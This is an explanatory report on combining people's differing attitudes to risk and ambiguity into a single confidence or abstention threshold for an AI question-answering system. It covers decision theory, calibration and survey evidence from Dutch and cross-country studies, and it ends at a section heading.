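# Combining people's differing attitudes to uncertainty into one target for an AI system

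## The problem and the concepts it needs

Anyone who builds an AI system to answer questions has to decide how sure it must be before it answers. Its users differ on this, but the system often has one setting for all of them. Combining their attitudes into one setting draws on decision theory, which studies choice under uncertainty, and welfare economics, which studies how to judge what is good for a group.

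Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a cough medicine is safe to take with a prescribed drug. The system's best answer is yes, and that answer has a 70% chance of being right. Ana wants to hear it because a probable answer is more useful to her than none. Ben and Chloe would rather hear "I don't know". If the chance were 80%, Ben would want the answer but Chloe still would not. All three accept the 70% figure but disagree about whether the system should give the answer.

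Declining to answer or act is called abstention. With a single setting, the system either answers when it is 70% sure, which Ben and Chloe don't want, or abstains and doesn't give Ana something she wanted. Users could state how sure they want the system to be, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that users rarely do. Somebody else then chooses the setting for them, or nobody chooses it and it is a by-product of training.

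### Known and unknown odds

The 70% figure could be based on a large trial or on a handful of case reports. Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, and "ambiguity" when they are unknown or imprecise. People often treat the two differently even when their best guess of the probability is the same.

The standard demonstration comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. Ellsberg asked people which urn they would rather draw from if a red ball paid $100, and then if a black ball did. Most chose the 50–50 urn both times.

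No single belief about the second urn can explain both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for red because red is likelier there must think the probability of red in the unknown urn is below one half. By the same reasoning, they must think the probability of black in the unknown urn is below one half too. But that urn contains only red and black balls, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. The choices therefore conflict with Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which a rational person acts as if they had a probability for every event and picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities.

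Ellsberg didn't think this was a mistake. He gave people time to reconsider after they had seen the conflict, and some changed their choices to remove it. Others kept theirs, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, and Ellsberg called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". His subjects were mostly economists and decision theorists at seminars, and the bets were hypothetical, so the exercise is poor evidence of how common the pattern is in the population. It's better read as an argument that a careful person can choose this way even after reflection.

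Ambiguity aversion is a preference for a bet with known odds over a comparable bet with unknown odds. A minority of Ellsberg's subjects preferred to bet on the urn with the unknown mix of colours, whichever colour they were betting on. He regarded them as no less reasonable, so anyone setting an AI system's level of caution can't assume that more aversion to ambiguity is more rational.

### Three ways to disagree

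People facing the same uncertain choice can differ in their beliefs (how likely they think each outcome is), their values (how good or bad they think each outcome would be), and their attitude to uncertainty (how their choices respond to risk and ambiguity, given their beliefs). Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) make much the same division in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, but they call values "tastes" and, in the third category, consider only attitudes to ambiguity.

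Ben might want the system to abstain for any of these three reasons. He might think the answer is only 50% likely to be right. He might accept the 70% but think a wrong answer about medicines would be very bad. Or he might accept the 70% as a best guess and not especially dread an error, but dislike relying on a number with so little evidence behind it. Someone who records only that Ben said no can't tell which reason he had, yet each calls for a different response. If he doubts the 70%, evidence about the medicine might change his belief. A bigger study that again found 70% wouldn't help if he dreads errors, but it could satisfy him if he objects to thin evidence.

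### Calibration and the answer threshold

So far the 70% has been assumed. To be useful, a system's stated probabilities need probability calibration, which means that they match how often the claims are true. Claims made at 80%, for example, are true 80% of the time. The usual example is a weather forecaster. A weak requirement is that the average forecast should match the share of days on which it rains. Kalai and colleagues cite a stricter version, due to the statistician Philip Dawid, which requires a match at every forecast level, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and so on.

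Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, so if an AI gives one answer about a cough medicine with 70% confidence, neither a right nor a wrong result shows that 70% was the wrong number. Calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but nearly useless. Nor does calibration settle whether an answer with a 70% chance of being right is good enough to give.

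For that, one needs to know how a person ranks a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer, and by how much. Give a right answer the value 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstention some value t in between. If the answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected value of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and abstaining has the value t for certain. So the system should answer when p is greater than t. This t is the answer threshold: the probability of being right above which a person wants the system to answer rather than abstain.

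Many people find it easier to think about the cost of an error. Put abstention at 0, keep a right answer at 1, and let a wrong answer cost L. Answering now has an expected value of p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, in other words when p > L/(1 + L). Hence

t = L/(1 + L), and in the other direction L = t/(1 − t).

The two versions are equivalent, because subtracting t from each of the first set of values and dividing by 1 − t gives the second set. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another scale, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstention, and the system should again answer exactly when p exceeds t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Moon also finds that small open models may abstain a great deal without following the threshold they are given.

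Ana considers a wrong answer about the medicine as bad as a right answer is good. Ben considers it three times as bad as a right answer is good, and Chloe nine times.

| User | Cost of an error (L) | Answer threshold (t) | Expected value of an answer at 70% | What the user wants at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | Answer |
| Ben | 3 | 0.75 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 | Abstain |
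| Chloe | 9 | 0.90 | 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 | Abstain |

The values of L and t are among those that Kalai and colleagues use in their experiments. (Their preprint of September 2025, *Why language models hallucinate*, prints a penalty of 2 beside the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

A person's L can vary with the kind of question. Ana may be much stricter about the load limit of a lift than about the meaning of an acronym. L also reflects both how bad the person thinks an error would be and their attitude to risk, because expected utility theory works out utilities from choices between gambles, which already include that attitude. Chloe's L of 9 therefore doesn't show whether she declines at 80% because she thinks an error would do enormous harm, or because she thinks the harm would be moderate but dislikes taking chances.

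The threshold also works only if the system is calibrated. Suppose a system assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Ben, whose threshold is 0.75, will then get those answers when he wanted the system to abstain, even though it appears to follow his instruction.

### Settings already in use

A developer who doesn't choose a value for L still ends up with one. A test that counts only right answers treats an error and an abstention alike, so L is 0 and the best policy is always to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores models on 6,000 questions with an index that penalizes errors and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. An error therefore cancels a right answer, which matches Ana's view. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one.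 Kalai and colleagues rightly call this ranking vague, since any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with it, and Ana, Ben and Chloe could all accept it.

A model may have something like a threshold even when no one has stated one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 38.6%. If that confidence were well calibrated, the model would be behaving as if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points for every point a right answer gained, which would make it less cautious than Ana.

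The choice of L can decide which system counts as better. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5, an OpenAI model, on 4,326 short factual questions, both in its ordinary form and with a filter that withheld the answer when two independent attempts disagreed. The ordinary version scored higher with no penalty for errors, 0.49 to 0.42, but the filtered version scored higher with L = 1, 0.28 to 0.05. These scores imply that the ordinary version was wrong on about 44% of the questions and the filtered version on about 14%. At Ben's L of 3, the filtered version would therefore score roughly zero, no better than a system that never answers. At Chloe's L of 9, both versions would score far below zero.

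In *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the penalty for an error in each question. This makes a test fair, but it doesn't identify the right penalty for a population. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the group of users, and that the thresholds a tester picks may be "somewhat arbitrary".

### When the probability is itself in doubt

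The threshold formula needs a single p, but under ambiguity there may not be one. For example, the evidence about the cough medicine might fit any probability from 55% to 85% that the answer is right, with 70% only the middle of that range. Decision theorists describe a person in this position with a set of priors, which are the probability distributions the person regards as possible when no single one is justified. An option's expected value depends on which distribution is used, so each option has a worst-case and a best-case expected value.

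The Hurwicz rule, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, turns these into one number:

value of an option = α × (worst expected value) + (1 − α) × (best expected value).

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the worst case counts, and at α = 0 only the best. This report follows Danan and colleagues, for whom a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. Some authors attach α to the best case instead, which reverses its meaning.

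Another of Ellsberg's urns shows how the rule works. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3. A bet on black wins with a probability from 0 to 2/3, which the rule counts as (1 − α) × 2/3. In a second pair of bets, each on two colours, "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, and "red or yellow" wins with a probability from 1/3 to 1, which the rule counts as 1 − 2α/3. In both pairs, the bet with unknown odds is worth less than the bet with known odds if α is above one half, and more if α is below it. So a person with α above one half takes the known odds both times, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did, and a person with α below one half takes the unknown odds both times, as a few did.

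In the medicine example, the range is 55% to 85%. Ana's threshold of 0.50 is below the whole range, so answering is better for her on every prior in the set. Chloe's threshold of 0.90 is above the whole range, so abstaining is better for her on every prior. Their values of α therefore make no difference. Ben's threshold of 0.75 is within the range, so his choice depends on α. Answering is worth 0.55α + 0.85(1 − α) to him, or 0.85 − 0.30α, which exceeds 0.75 only if α is less than one third. He therefore prefers an answer at α = 0.2 but not at α = 0.5.

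Even Ana could change her mind if the evidence were thinner and the range ran from 40% to 100%, still centred on 70%. Answering would then be worth 1 − 0.6α to her. With an α of 0.9 that comes to 0.46, which is below her threshold of 0.50. An onlooker would think she was as afraid of errors as Ben, though her L would still be 1.

The rule uses only the two ends of the range, so it cannot reflect a person's view that 70% is more plausible than either end. Ellsberg's 1961 rule can, because it gives separate weight to a best estimate. Using a single α per person also simplifies the model of Danan and colleagues, which allows α to vary from one option to another.

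### What there is to combine

A target is the setting that developers tune a system to for the whole population. It can be a reported probability, such as the 70% attached to the answer about the medicine; an answer threshold, such as 0.75; or an attitude parameter, such as a value of α that the system applies when the evidence supports a range of probabilities.

When questions have true answers, we can check reported probabilities against observed frequencies. For example, we can collect the claims given a 70% probability and see whether about 70% of them were right. We may not be able to do this for a question like whether a joke is offensive, because it may have no true answer.

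Facts of this kind cannot show whether a threshold or an α is correct. Careful questioning may well establish that Ben's threshold is 0.75 and Ana's is 0.50, but nothing about medicines or the system's error rate establishes that either number is correct for both of them. This is a reason to keep the settings separate. A developer who wanted a more cautious system could make it abstain more often by having it report 60% where the frequency is 70%, but it would then give everyone a false figure, including Ana, who only wanted to know the odds.

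An aggregation rule takes something from each member of a group, such as a vote, a ranking or a number, and returns one result for the group. Examples include majority voting and taking the median, which would give 0.75 for the three users' thresholds. Since no observation can show that a rule has returned the correct threshold, economists judge rules by the conditions they satisfy. The best known condition is the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must place it higher.

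When probabilities are known, the principle partly constrains the choice of a single threshold for the three users. They all want the system to abstain at 40% and answer at 95%, and any threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 respects both agreements. The principle doesn't determine which threshold in that range to choose, because the users don't all agree there. Impossibility theorems show that even this modest principle can't be satisfied in general once people's values differ and some people are sensitive to ambiguity.

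Ordinary preference aggregation starts from each person's ranking of the options. When the choices are uncertain, each option is a list of what would happen in each possible state of the world, and a person's ranking of these options mixes belief, value and attitude. Ben would rank abstaining above answering whether he doubts the 70%, dreads an error or dislikes thin evidence. Combining people's attitudes while basing beliefs on the evidence therefore requires separating the three first, and a single yes or no from each person isn't enough to do that.

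## How a person's attitude to uncertainty is measured

Ben could have refused the answer about the medicine because of his beliefs, his values or his attitude to uncertainty. Economists tell these apart by asking people to make many choices that differ in only one respect. Their main method is to find a person's matching probability for an event. This is the known probability of winning a prize that the person finds just as good as winning the same prize if the event occurs. If Ben finds a 45% chance of winning €20 on a wheel of fortune just as good as winning €20 if the stock market rises, his matching probability for a rise is 45%.

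### From choices to a matching probability

Few people could state such a number if asked, so von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, inferred it from simple choices between two bets. One bet paid €20 if a stated event occurred on the Amsterdam stock exchange over the next six months. The other was a lottery that paid €20 with a stated probability.

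The online appendix to an earlier version, by von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), gives the sequence of lotteries. Suppose the event is that €1,000 invested in the stock index will be worth more than €1,000 in six months. Ben first chooses a lottery with a 50% chance of winning over a bet on this event. He then chooses the bet over lotteries with a 10%, 30% and 40% chance, offered in that order. His point of indifference therefore lies between 40% and 50%. Three or four choices narrow it to an interval of ten percentage points or less, and the midpoint, here 45%, can serve as the estimate.

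In this design, choosing the stock-market bet makes the next lottery more generous, so some respondents might misreport their preferences early on to get better lotteries later. To prevent this, a random draw before the first choice determined which question would count for payment, and respondents saw only a meaningless code for it. Those who never reached that question answered it at the end. Winners received their €20 six months later.

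Both bets pay either €20 or nothing, which is why a person's attitude to risk drops out. Let U be the value of €20 to Ben, and count winning nothing as 0. Let w(q) be the weight he gives to a known probability q, which need not equal q, and let W(E) be the weight he gives to the event E. When he is indifferent,

W(E) × U = w(q) × U.

U cancels, leaving W(E) = w(q), so Ben treats the event exactly as he treats a known probability of q. Any general wariness of gambles lowers both sides equally. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, prove the result for a model that includes most of the popular theories of choice under ambiguity. Asking Ben how much cash he would accept in place of the stock-market bet would have worked less well, because a low figure could come from a dislike of risk or of ambiguity.

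Because of the same cancellation, a matching probability contains no information about how bad Ben thinks an error would be, so his answer threshold must be measured separately. The threshold is also a point of indifference, between giving no answer and giving one with a known chance of being right, so a similar series of choices could in principle find it.

### Removing beliefs from the measure

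Ben's 45% could still mean either that he dislikes unknown odds or that he thinks the market will probably fall. Ellsberg's urns avoid this problem because nobody has a reason to think one colour is more likely than another. Real events don't have this symmetry. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, solved the problem by combining events so that the person's beliefs cancel out, whatever they are.

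In the simplest version, Ben also bets on the opposite event. The probabilities he gives to a rise and to no rise must add up to 100%, so his two matching probabilities would also add up to 100% if he treated ambiguous and known odds alike. If they are 45% and 40%, the missing 15 percentage points indicate ambiguity aversion.

The full version divides the possible outcomes into three events that don't overlap. In the Dutch study, the €1,000 could end up above €1,100, below €950 or in between. Respondents bet on each of these single events and on each composite event, which combines two of them. Let m_s be the mean matching probability of the single events and m_c that of the composite events. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in the first version of the same paper, define two indices:

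b = 1 − m_c − m_s (ambiguity aversion)

a = 3 × (1/3 − (m_c − m_s)) (likelihood insensitivity).

If a person treats ambiguous events as if their odds were known, the matching probabilities of the three single events add up to 1, so their average, m_s, is 1/3. Each single event belongs to two composite events, so the matching probabilities of the three composite events add up to 2, and their average, m_c, is 2/3. Both indices are then zero, whether the person expects a boom or a crash.

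A positive b means aversion to ambiguity, and a negative b means a preference for it. Likelihood insensitivity means reacting too little to differences in how likely ambiguous events are. It reaches 1 when a person values a bet on two of the three events no more, on average, than a bet on one.

Beliefs also cancel out for people who aren't neutral. Suppose a person's matching probability for an event they believe has probability P is u + vP, where u and v are fixed. The mean of P is 1/3 over the single events and 2/3 over the composite ones, so m_s = u + v/3 and m_c = u + 2v/3. Substituting gives b = 1 − v − 2u and a = 1 − v, neither of which depends on P. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) later extended the approach with improved indices that hold under all the popular theories of ambiguity.

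The average answers in the Dutch study show how the indices work.

| Value of €1,000 after six months | Mean matching probability | Mean for the opposite event | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above €1,100 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Below €950 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| €950 to €1,100 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.427 (m_s) | 0.50 (m_c) | 0.927 |

So b is 1 − 0.927, or about 0.07, and a is 3 × (0.333 − 0.073), or about 0.78. The table shows the insensitivity. Bets on a large gain and on a large loss have matching probabilities of 0.36 each, 0.72 in total, but a single bet that wins in either case has a matching probability of only 0.42.

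The researchers' own calculations with these indices give nearly the same result. They report half of b, which averages 0.039 in the 2022 appendix, so b is about 0.08. The mean of a in that appendix is 0.81. Rounding in the published averages could explain differences of this size. The main estimates in the 2025 paper, however, are about 0.07 for b and only 0.58 for a. These estimates come from a model that treats contradictory answers as mistakes, whereas the indices can count such answers as insensitivity.

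### What the two numbers mean for a choice

The median person in the main estimates has a b of about 0.06 and an a of 0.6. This person treats an ambiguous event they think is 25% likely like a known 37% chance, a 50% event like a known 47%, and a 75% event like a known 57%. They therefore prefer unknown odds when the event is unlikely and known odds when it is likely. Dimmock and colleagues found the same pattern with urns in an earlier Dutch survey. Their respondents' mean matching probabilities were 0.22, 0.40 and 0.69 for draws that an ambiguity-neutral person would put at 10%, 50% and 90%. It can therefore be wrong to call a population "ambiguity averse" without saying how likely the event is.

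AI systems mostly answer when they are probably right, and in that range insensitivity adds to caution. Suppose Ben had the median values and, on thin evidence, thought the system's answer about the medicine was 90% likely to be right. He would treat it like a known 63% chance, which is below his threshold of 75%, so he would rather have no answer. This assumes people treat medical answers like stock-market bets, which the study didn't test.

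The 2022 appendix also shows how the indices relate to a set of priors. On this reading, a is the width of the range of probabilities that the person considers possible. The Hurwicz weight α on the worst case, as the previous section defined it, is then

α = 1/2 + b/(2a).

With the mean values of 0.07 and 0.58, α is about 0.56, so the average respondent gives the worst case only slightly more weight than the best case. In Ben's example, most of the fall from 90% to 63% comes from the width of the range.

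The case for building a population's attitude into an AI system is stronger for aversion than for insensitivity, under either interpretation of the insensitivity index a. If a reflects how vague people think the odds are, it is closer to a belief than to a taste, and better evidence could change it. Baillon and colleagues also describe a as a cognitive tendency to blur different likelihoods together, and a system that copied this would copy people's difficulty with probabilities.

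### The Dutch panel study

Von Gaudecker and colleagues recruited from a panel that represents Dutch households, inviting the person in each household who makes the financial decisions. The final sample is the 2,177 people who took part in at least two of six survey waves between November 2018 and May 2021. Their average age was 57, so they don't represent the users of a typical AI system well, but few other groups have answered the same questions about ambiguity so often. The expected payment was about €51 an hour, which gave them a reason to take the choices seriously.

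Respondents' answers often contradicted one another. An investment worth more than €1,100 is also worth more than €1,000, so a bet on the first can't reasonably be worth more than a bet on the second. In 14% of comparisons of this kind, the narrower event had the higher matching probability. In each wave, 55% of people contradicted themselves in this way at least once. The contradictions were more common when respondents had judged the two events to be closer in frequency. The rate was 24% for a pair judged to occur 69% and 47% of the time, and 10% for a pair judged at 69% and 22%. People who are unsure what a bet is worth to them would make this kind of mistake. The researchers therefore estimated the size of each person's random errors as well as their aversion and insensitivity.

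People's attitudes to uncertainty were stable across the survey waves, but the individual measurements were noisy. A person's aversion in one of the first three waves had a correlation of only about 0.25 with their aversion in one of the last three, and for insensitivity the figure was 0.36. These are similar to the correlations that other studies find for risk aversion. Correlations this low can arise because attitudes change or because each survey measures them badly. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a second early wave to correct for the errors in the first, assuming that errors in different waves are unrelated. After this correction, differences between people in the early waves carried over almost one for one to the later waves, with coefficients of 0.95 to 0.99.

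In November 2019, respondents bet on the coming winter, for example on whether it would be at least 1°C warmer than the average of the previous five winters. After a similar correction, aversion carried over fully from the stock market to the weather (coefficient 1.04), but insensitivity carried over only partly (0.60). This fits the view that aversion is a trait of the person, while insensitivity depends partly on what the uncertainty is about. The Hurwicz α depends on both, so it can differ between domains. Both tasks were €20 bets on a published number, so a user's attitude to medical advice could still be different, and the researchers name health as an area that needs study.

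To summarize the variation, they used an algorithm that puts similar people into groups, and settled on four.

| Type | Share of people | b | a | Size of random errors (standard deviation) | University or college degree | Average age | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near ambiguity neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 56% | 54 | 40% |
| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 33% | 55 | 60% |
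| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | −0.11 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 38% | 57 | 52% |
| High noise | 20% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 28% | 65 | 47% |

The near-neutral group also had the highest incomes and scored best on a numeracy test, while the high-noise group scored worst. The number of groups was chosen partly for convenience. One statistical criterion favoured three and another favoured fourteen, and people vary a good deal within each group. Still, the table makes it hard to call any attitude typical, since the average b of 0.07 describes neither the 27% who clearly dislike ambiguity nor the 23% who mildly prefer it.

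The types also help predict how people invest their own money. Members of the ambiguity-averse group were 23 percentage points less likely than the near-neutral group to own risky assets such as shares. The gap was still 8 points after the researchers controlled for wealth, education, numeracy, risk aversion and other characteristics. The same controls shrank the ambiguity-seeking group's gap from 10 points to less than 2, which was no longer statistically significant. The link suggests that the small bets measure something that matters outside the survey, though the study doesn't show that ambiguity aversion keeps people out of the stock market.

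### What noisy answers do to an aggregate

Random errors make a population look more divided than it is. When the researchers estimated b separately for each wave, its standard deviation was about 0.32. When they assumed that each person's attitude was constant and used all their waves together, the standard deviation fell to about 0.22. The variance fell by roughly half, although the people were the same. Some of the remaining variance is probably error too.

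The mean of b barely changed, staying at about 0.07, so even a lot of noise has little effect on a rule that averages people's aversion, as long as the errors balance out, but it can distort a rule that protects the most cautious people. To satisfy everyone except the most averse 5%, a developer would have to allow for a b of 0.60 with the single-wave estimates, but only 0.44 with the combined estimates. The higher figure partly reflects people who happened to give unusually cautious answers on the day they were surveyed.

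For insensitivity, noise can also distort the mean. If someone chooses by tossing a coin, their matching probabilities will average about 0.5 for single and composite events alike, so b comes out near 0 and a near 1. They look completely insensitive to likelihood, although their choices contain no information about their attitude. With the simple indices, about a quarter of the Dutch sample had a value of a above 1, the value for complete insensitivity. The model with explicit errors gave a lower mean and better predicted choices left out of the estimation.

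Average choices can give a misleading picture of a person's attitude to ambiguity, as the high-noise group shows. Suppose people choose between an ambiguous bet on an event and a lottery with the same probability. For events they think 25%, 50% and 75% likely, people in the high-noise group choose the bet 60%, 45% and 30% of the time, according to the model, and those in the near-neutral group choose it 70%, 50% and 31% of the time. The high-noise group's choices are weak evidence of its attitude, because it contradicted itself in 25% of the comparisons between narrower and wider events, about twice as often as the other groups. An analyst who saw only how often each group chose the bet might conclude that both care little about ambiguity.

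Based on the figures in the table, the average aversion is about 0.07 with or without this group. But leaving the group out would make older and less educated people underrepresented, because it is the oldest group and 42% of its members have no more than a lower secondary education, compared with 26% of the whole sample. Giving noisy answers less weight would have the same effect to a smaller degree. Asking these people more questions, or simpler ones, would cost more but would keep them in the sample.

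This kind of noise also appears outside questions about the stock market. Dimmock and colleagues asked people two check questions after the urn choices, and 20% contradicted themselves on the first and 34% on the second. A programming error raised these figures by making some check questions too similar to the original ones. But in an experiment the paper cites, students faced the same choice twice within ten minutes, and 29% of the choices were inconsistent.

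### Questionnaires and unpaid choices

Psychologists often use questionnaires instead. People rate how far they agree with statements about unclear or unpredictable situations, and researchers add up the ratings to score tolerance of ambiguity or intolerance of uncertainty. These questionnaires cost little to run and can cover parts of life where bets would be impractical. However, they don't separate a person's attitude to uncertainty from their beliefs and values, and a score can't be turned into an α or an answer threshold without further assumptions. Neither Dutch study compares its paid choices with such a questionnaire, so their results don't show whether one can replace the other.

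Dimmock and colleagues tested a different shortcut, asking the same questions without paying. Half of their respondents could win €15 on one of their choices, and the other half only imagined the prize. The average b was 0.12 with real money and 0.07 without, and almost all of the difference came from people with little education. A developer who surveyed users without paying them could therefore underestimate how much this group dislikes unknown odds. In the unpaid group, people who trusted others less also appeared more averse to ambiguity, and the measured attitudes rarely helped to explain financial decisions.

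## What demographics and context explain

Studies with large samples have found that facts such as age, sex, education and country are poor guides to any one person's attitude to uncertainty. Inferring attitudes from these facts would have been much easier than measuring them directly, since few developers could put dozens of paid bets to every user.

### Thirty countries, one experiment

In *Off the charts* (2018), l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries, from Ethiopia to the United States. They used two urns, each with eight numbered balls. The first contained the numbers 1 to 8 once each. The second also used numbers from 1 to 8, but some could be missing and others repeated. A typical bet paid the local equivalent of €20 if the ball drawn was a 1 or a 2, which is a 2/8 chance with the first urn and an unknown chance with the second.

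The researchers didn't use matching probabilities. They looked for each student's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount of money that the student found just as good as the bet. They then compared the two urns:

ambiguity premium = (certainty equivalent with known odds − certainty equivalent with unknown odds) / (best outcome − worst outcome).

If a student values a €20 bet at €9 with known odds and at €7 with unknown odds, the premium is (9 − 7)/20, or 0.10. The student would give up roughly ten percentage points in the chance of winning to avoid the unknown odds. Because the premium is the difference between two noisy answers, it may be noisier than a matching probability.

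When the bets were on gains, students in every country were averse to ambiguity on average, with an overall premium of about 0.08. For losses, students first received €20 and then faced bets that could take it away. The overall premium was about 0.03 lower for these bets. In Peru, Tunisia and the UK, the average premium for losses was too close to zero to rule out neutrality, and Nigerian students preferred the unknown odds.

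Students in richer countries were more averse to ambiguity over gains. Using eleven variables, including income, inequality, legal history and distance from the equator, l'Haridon and colleagues explained 85% of the variation between countries for gains and 45% for losses. These figures are less impressive than they look because eleven variables can fit thirty countries fairly easily. The researchers mention the number of available variables as a possible reason they explained so much.

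Differences between countries made up only 0.8% of the variation among all the answers. Differences between students in the same country made up another 16% to 18%, and more than four-fifths came from differences among the answers each student gave to different bets. Sex, age, grades, subject of study and cultural attitudes explained only 2.7% of the variation between individuals for gains and 3.6% for losses. Together, everything the researchers knew about the students and their countries explained about 1% of all the variation in answers about gains.

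Sex is a good example of how weak the links are. Women's premium for gains was about one percentage point higher than men's, but there was no difference for losses. L'Haridon and colleagues compare their result for gains with four earlier studies, of which one found the same, two found the opposite and one found no difference.

Demographics explain only slightly more of the variation in ambiguity attitudes in the general population than among students, even though students are an unusually uniform group. In the representative Dutch survey by Dimmock and colleagues, a long list of characteristics, including age, education, income, wealth and financial literacy, explained at most 5.4% of the variation in any measure of ambiguity attitude. L'Haridon and colleagues report 2.6% for a similar American survey.

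Measurement noise is probably part of the reason demographics explain so little of the variation in attitudes to uncertainty. When the students priced two nearly identical bets, the correlation between the two premiums was only 0.24 for unlikely gains and 0.53 for likely ones. Demographics can't predict random errors, so better measurement might raise the share of variation they explain. But that share would have to rise many times over before anyone could infer a person's attitude from demographics alone.

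### Why a real difference can predict so little

Most pairs of countries in this experiment differed by more than chance would explain, but students within a country differed more. The standard deviation of the premium was about 0.02 between countries and about 0.09 between students within a country. If one country is a standard deviation above the average and another is a standard deviation below it, their average premiums are about 0.04 apart. If premiums follow a bell curve, a student picked at random from the first country will be more averse than one picked at random from the second about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the two countries had the same average.

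The same arithmetic applies to answer thresholds. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages that differ by d, and that thresholds within each group have a standard deviation of s. The share of the total variation that group membership explains is

(d/2)² / ((d/2)² + s²).

This comes to 3% when d is about 0.35 times s. If s is 0.15, the group averages differ by about 0.05, for example 0.70 and 0.75. A survey with 1,000 people in each group would easily detect this gap, which is more than seven times its standard error. But using the group average instead of the overall average to guess a particular user's threshold would shrink the typical error by only about 1.5%.

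A developer can learn from a survey that older users are more cautious on average and still have almost no idea whether a given 70-year-old is more cautious than a given 30-year-old. A model given only users' age, sex and nationality would also struggle to predict which of two users is more cautious.

### What demographic weighting repairs

Group differences matter more when the aim is to estimate a population's average. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, with average thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. The true average is 0.70. If 90% of the people who answer a survey belong to the first group, the survey gives

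0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62.

Demographic weighting corrects this by giving each respondent a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each member of the first group counts as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, of a person, and each member of the second counts as 0.5/0.1, or 5 people. The weighted average is 0.70, which matches the population average.

The correction makes the average less precise. In the survey of 1,000 people, the 100 respondents from the second group now account for half the total weight. If thresholds vary equally within both groups, the weighted average is only as precise as an average from 360 people sampled in the right proportions.

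Weighting also doesn't resolve disagreement within the groups. Suppose half of the first group want a threshold of 0.45 and half want 0.75, while the second group is split between 0.65 and 0.95. The group averages are still 0.6 and 0.8, and the weighted average is 0.70, but nobody wants 0.70. At that threshold, half the people would sometimes miss answers they wanted, and the other half would sometimes get answers they didn't want. Most of the disagreement in this example is within the groups, even though group membership explains about 31% of the variation, roughly ten times the share in the 30-country experiment.

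Weighting also cannot make up for people who never answered. If the most cautious members of the second group ignore survey invitations, those who do reply will be less cautious than the group as a whole, and counting each of them five times amplifies the error. The same problem is more obvious in the 30-country sample, which contains only students, so no weighting could make it represent pensioners.

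With the smaller gap of 0.05 between groups, the same lopsided sample would be off by only 0.02. Weighting would correct much less, but it is still worth doing because it takes little effort.

### Odds, gains and losses

The students' answers varied more with the bet than with the student's nationality. In the line that l'Haridon and colleagues fitted to their data, the average premium for gains rose from about 0.02 when the chance of winning was around 1/8 to 0.15 when it was around 7/8. That is a shift of 13 percentage points among the same people in the same session, compared with one point between women and men.

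The pattern reversed for losses. Students were averse to ambiguity by about 0.07 when a loss was unlikely and close to neutral when it was likely. The patterns for gains and losses both fit likelihood insensitivity, which makes a probable gain seem less probable and an improbable loss seem more probable.

The likelihood of winning explained only 4.7% of the variation in a student's separate answers about gains, because those answers were so noisy. Knowing it therefore wouldn't help much in predicting a single choice. But a shift of 13 points is large for a developer who wants an average.

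An attitude parameter that fits a user on one kind of question can misrepresent them on another. The students disliked unknown odds when they faced a small chance of a loss or a large chance of a gain, but hardly minded them when they faced a small chance of a gain. For someone using an AI system, the first kind of question might be whether a drug has a rare but serious side effect, the second whether an established treatment will work, and the third whether an experimental treatment will help after others have failed. A developer who measured aversion with the first two kinds of question and applied it to the third would make the system more cautious than people wanted.

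How the odds are presented may also matter. In earlier experiments, people disliked ambiguity most when they compared known and unknown odds side by side. The students priced the two urns in separate parts of the session, so l'Haridon and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound. An AI system that displayed a well-supported probability next to a poorly supported one might make users more wary of the second than if they saw it alone.

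### Work and personal life

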